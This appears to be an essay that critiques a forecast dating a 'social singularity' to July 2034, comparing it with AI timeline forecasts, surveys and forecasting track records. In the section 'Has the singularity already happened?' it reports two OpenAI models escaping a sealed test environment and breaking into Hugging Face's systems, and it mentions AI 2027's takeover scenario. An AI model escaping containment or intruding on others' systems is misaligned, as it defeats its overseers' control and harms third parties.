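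Pedersen could answer that he worries about coherence as well as speed, and officials here acted quickly but without much coherence. They used a tool designed for foreign trade to control a domestic product launch, under a system that the government says doesn't exist. This was a failure of process, but it happened because the administration preferred discretion to written rules. Nothing suggests that too many AI surprises had left it unable to write them.

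The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more orderly. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready. It is too early to say how good the audits will be. Still, ten months after Pedersen's post, the government and six of the most important companies had agreed on specific steps and deadlines.

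### Are investors betting on the curve?

Pedersen reports that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big US firms, made up 40.7% of its value in 2025, more than at the peak of the dot-com boom. He also reports that the Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, stood at 39.4. He says it was last that high in 1999.

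These figures measure a level. The comparison with 1999 weakens his argument, because investors reached the same valuation then without modern AI. Share prices later fell by about half, which hurt many people, but governments and voters could still make decisions about the internet. The concentration figure also can't exceed 100%, because it measures ten companies' share of an index.

Pedersen thinks the boom needs only "enough people who believe the curve keeps going up". His own figures suggest that rising profits have supported it too. He says that since ChatGPT came out, AI-related stocks have produced 75% of the index's returns and 80% of its earnings growth. If investors had been buying on belief alone, these companies' share of the returns would probably be well above their share of the earnings growth, but it is slightly below.

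Much of the profit, though, goes to companies that sell chips and equipment to other AI companies, which buy them because they expect AI to pay off later. If that expectation faded, profits would fall along with share prices. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, according to Goldman's tracker, an increase equal to 2.1% of the economy, so a loss of confidence would affect much more than the stock market. AI is clearly the main cause here, and Pedersen is right that expectations about it are moving enormous sums. But crashes have happened before, and he doesn't explain how one would stop people from deciding what to do about AI.

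### Trust and fear

Pedersen says that when governments can't keep up, trust in them "doesn't erode, it collapses", and then cites a drop in global trust in AI to 56%. But trust in AI is different from trust in government. Someone might distrust AI and want the government to regulate it, which would be a sign of faith in government. And 56% is still a majority, so the figure doesn't show much of a collapse in trust in AI either.

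He then reports that use of AI rose by 13% in a year while confidence in it fell by 18%, and concludes that "the more people use it, the less they trust it". That doesn't follow from the two totals, because existing users may have lost confidence, or people who had never used AI may have become more suspicious while users stayed happy. Telling these apart would require following the same people over time. It also matters whether confidence fell by 18% or by 18 percentage points. Starting from 60%, it would fall to 49% in the first case and 42% in the second.

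Losing some confidence might be healthy. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has probably caught it making things up, and now checks its answers. Pedersen lists the loss of confidence under "People are losing the thread", but it could equally mean that people understand chatbots better.

Fear of losing work to AI is widespread. Pedersen cites a finding that 60% of US workers believe AI will cut more jobs than it creates. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 62% of people in France think AI puts jobs at risk, citing a 2025 survey on digital technology. The French statement is easier to agree with, because someone can believe that AI puts some jobs at risk and still expect it to create more than it destroys. Tom's Hardware mentions research by the consultancy Mercer in which over 40% of workers reported some anxiety about AI.

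Each of these was measured only once, so none can show that fear is accelerating. Pedersen also cites therapists who report a surge in what they call FOBO, the fear of becoming obsolete, and he quotes a patient's description of it. The description is moving, but therapists see people who have come for help, and he doesn't say how many.

Workers' fear of losing jobs to AI seems to far exceed the losses so far. Most workers expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while employers blamed it in 2026 for cutting roughly one US job in 880. This gap fits rather well with Pedersen's claim that people are reacting to AI's trajectory instead of its present effects. It also fits the milder explanation that people were asked about the future and gave a reasonable answer.

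### What researchers can check

According to Pedersen, less than a third of AI research is reproducible and under 5% of researchers share their code. He doesn't give figures from five or ten years ago, so even if these are right, reproducibility and code sharing could be getting better or worse. Other fields also have poor reproducibility. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments in 2015, only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Language models didn't cause that problem, and many psychologists responded to it by registering their study plans in advance and sharing their data.

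His claim that AI companies know more than the public is stronger. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research are an example. Lawmakers who want to know how fast AI is improving have to rely on companies with an interest in the answer, which could lead to bad decisions. Disclosure laws could reduce this secrecy even if AI progress doesn't slow.

Pedersen also complains that the experts who testify before Congress contradict each other. They do so on most subjects, partly because each party invites its own witnesses.

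### The election came and went

Pedersen's political evidence in February was mostly predictions. He cites an essay in Foreign Affairs about a "coming" backlash against AI and a claim in HuffPost that AI would define the 2026 midterms. He says all his examples are "descriptions of 2026, not predictions for 2034", but these two were about a part of 2026 that hadn't happened yet, so they can now be checked.

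AI was an issue in the 2026 midterms, but not the main one. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Pedersen was right that the subject would cut across party lines. But according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, mostly for other reasons.

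This is the only one of Pedersen's subjects where AI is clearly the cause and attention clearly rose during the year, but it is also the one that fits his conclusion least well. Voters worried about AI, candidates took up those worries, and campaign groups that favour stronger safety rules did well, while industry-backed groups did poorly. Transformer now considers strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature. The election was itself a collective decision, and it seems to have made a decision about AI easier.

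### Slow institutions slow the machines too

Pedersen treats slow institutions purely as a danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If a hospital takes two years to approve a diagnostic system, patients wait two years for the benefits, but staff and regulators have that time to prepare.

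Surveys of businesses support this. Genre and Parpais analysed the answers of some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France in early 2026. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and they expected larger gains and some job losses over the next three years. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main difficulty is now organising work so that AI makes a lasting difference, rather than adopting it. In the United States, 25% of business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Lichtenberg. That is 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier, so the obstacles to adoption are weaker than they expected.

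Slow approval processes also restrain only the people who have to go through them. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't wait for its approval committee, and a slow hospital will be slow to fix the security flaw. Pedersen's worry is much more convincing for attacks and accidents, which he hardly mentions, than for layoffs. Kapoor and colleagues take this side of the problem seriously, calling for institutional reform and describing society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

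### From a count of papers to a failed decision

Pedersen's social claims wouldn't support a date of July 2034 even if they were all true, because he never connects them to the paper count. To make that connection, he would need to show that more papers about emergence mean more surprises from AI, that these surprises reach the people who run governments and companies, and that they use up some limited capacity to respond. The first claim is doubtful, since the count also rises when more researchers join the field. He offers no evidence for the other two. Ministers don't read the papers, and an agency with more work can hire staff, set priorities or use AI to help.

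Even with all of those steps in place, the breakdown would come before the pole, because institutions become overloaded once the rate of surprises exceeds some finite limit. If the height of Pedersen's curve above its baseline is that rate, a society that could cope with twice the February 2026 level would become overloaded around the end of April 2030, and one that could cope with ten times that level would become overloaded in September 2033. An exponential or a rising straight line would eventually cross those levels too. To predict the date of a social singularity, you would have to measure society's capacity to respond, which Pedersen doesn't try to do.

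If institutions were already past their limit in 2026, as Pedersen says, then the overload came more than eight years before the pole, and the countdown's end date doesn't mark any particular event. arXiv, the institution that deals with these papers most directly, was overwhelmed. Its volunteers complained, and it changed its rules twice in a year.

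## How does July 2034 compare with other dates for transformative AI?

July 2034 is later than most of the dates that AI companies give for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is earlier than the dates in surveys of AI researchers. Pedersen is forecasting when people will no longer be able to decide what to do about machines, while nearly everyone else is forecasting what machines will be able to do, so we can't tell from the comparison whether he is too bold or too cautious.

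The table lists the main dates. Kurzweil's come from AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, and he kept both dates in his 2024 sequel. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. His dates come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

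| Who | What event | When | By what method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "The singularity" | Already under way in July 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Personal judgement |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 (median in December 2025) | Combined forecasts of about 1,700 people |
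| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (median in April 2026) | Simulation and judgement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 (median in July 2026) | Simulation and judgement |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes for human in conversation | 2029 | Trends in computing power |
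| Cam Pedersen | People can't make coherent collective decisions about machines | July 18, 2034 | Hyperbola fitted to a count of papers |
| Ray Kurzweil | The technological singularity | 2045 | Trends in computing power |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (50% chance) | Expert survey |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI exists | 2060 (50% chance) | Forecasting tournament |

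A median date is one that the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. OpenAI's date is a target, and the company will largely judge for itself whether it has been met. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had already reached the previous stage, an "automated research intern".

### Would superintelligence prove Pedersen right?

Pedersen writes that "The actual capabilities are almost beside the point", so his date has to be judged by how governments respond to AI rather than by when superintelligence arrives. He would be wrong if superintelligence arrived in 2029 and governments agreed on how to handle it, but right if governments were too confused to act on AI in 2034, even if superintelligence still hadn't arrived by 2050.

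AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, describes a future in which the two events don't coincide. The United States and China agree to slow AI down, and each can check that the other complies. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. July 2034 would then fall during perhaps the most ambitious collective decision about machines ever made, with the economy growing faster than any country's ever has. The group presents the scenario as a proposal and gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

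The earlier scenario, AI 2027, ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. As in Pedersen's forecast, people would lose the ability to make collective decisions, but here AIs or a few powerful people would take it from them. That would happen years before 2034 and wouldn't depend on how many surprises the public could absorb.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that society will change more slowly than AI, even if AIs think 100 times as fast as people, because people will still think at their usual speed. He expects AI assistants to close part of the gap. If they do, people's capacity to handle surprises will rise along with the number of surprises, a possibility Pedersen doesn't consider.

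### Has the singularity already happened?

On July 25, 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) that the singularity has not arrived. They use Vinge's 1993 definition, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves, and argue that today's systems do neither. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in.

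That is true of any single model, but it doesn't rule out a loop like Good's, which runs from one model to the next. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up work on its successors. But people still run the process and can stop it, so Riemer and Peter are probably right that this isn't Vinge's singularity. Altman didn't say which definition he meant.

Pedersen and Altman both think something called the singularity has begun. Altman expects it to be "awesome for the world", but Pedersen is referring to layoffs and failing institutions.

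### A date needs a threshold

Kurzweil got a date without a pole. He extrapolated steadily growing computing power and chose a level that would count as the singularity.

In AI Impacts' reconstruction of Kurzweil's calculation, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would add 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, so the same spending would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year, which Kurzweil called the singularity.

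AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil's argument doesn't explain why a billion is the right number. If matching human brains were enough, the date would be in the early 2030s, close to Pedersen's. Kurzweil also assumes that software will keep up with hardware, based on an optimistic reading of progress in brain science. But he names his threshold, so readers who reject it can work out another date, which Pedersen's readers can't do.

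### A simulation with its assumptions on show

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain a simplified version of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This version uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

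Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028.

Readers who disagree with the doubling time or the starting uplift can change them and get a different date. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a METR study whose result METR thinks is too low. Starting from that figure would take almost nine doublings and move the date to spring 2030.

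The full model simulates many futures with different settings to estimate a probability for every date. With one team member's settings, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes. He therefore leaves a 20% chance that AI won't have reached even this coding milestone by January 2035, six months after Pedersen's date.

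Kokotajlo was struck that three versions of the model, based on uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three, and the team admits that it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down, transformative AI arriving later than forecast won't show that the model was wrong.

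### Asking experts and combining forecasts

Surveys rely on many people's opinions rather than a modeller's assumptions. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. When asked when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

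Survey forecasts also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If half the respondents were almost sure of 2030 and half of 2100, averaging their probabilities would give about a 50% chance by any year in between, so the median could be any of those years.

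Metaculus combines forecasts on questions with written rules for deciding the answer, so people can agree on whether the event has happened. But the rules can be odd. "Weakly general" AI has to do well on a school maths exam and also play an old video game, so the forecast date might be a poor guide to AI's effect on the world.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses the same principle with invited forecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe monthly forecasts from 339 experts. They began collecting these forecasts because public arguments about AI rarely lead to claims precise enough to prove false. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

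The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 will score 0.16 if it arrives in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster's average over dozens of questions is a much better guide to whether to trust them than a single score.

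Nobody could score Pedersen's forecast this way, because he gives no test for whether people can still make coherent decisions and doesn't say how likely it is that the breakdown will never come.

### How have recent forecasts scored?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress and found that most were too low. The table gives the main examples from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

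| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
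| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts made smaller ones. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

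Several of Todd's forecasts were too low for the same reason. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasters had also been more accurate over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

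Superforecasters even underestimated how soon AI would match them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as their median date for AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. Experts said 2030 and the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment points out that most of the questions settled so far are short-term and have plenty of data, which suits AI.

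AI progress has been slower overall than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided actual progress on each measure by the progress in the scenario. They first put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and the group's August update raised that estimate to 70–90%. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company.

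### What 18 months can say about eight years

Nearly everyone has underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd's forecasters did so because they doubted that a fast trend would last. Pedersen extended the trend in his data to infinity, so their mistake is no reason to move his date earlier.

Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of Metaculus forecasts on AI cited a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting AI to progress faster than it did.

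Forecast errors also grow with time. If you expect time horizons to double every seven months but they double every 3.6 months, your forecast will be too low by a factor of about five after 18 months. Over the eight years and five months between Pedersen's post and his date, the same mistake would make it too low by a factor of more than 12,000, if the trend lasted that long.

Todd's review is also mostly about tests, revenue and mathematics. On society, he judges that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The forecast closest to Pedersen's subject is AI 2027's prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call it their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They still think AI has become much more prominent, and wonder whether they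 picked the wrong survey.
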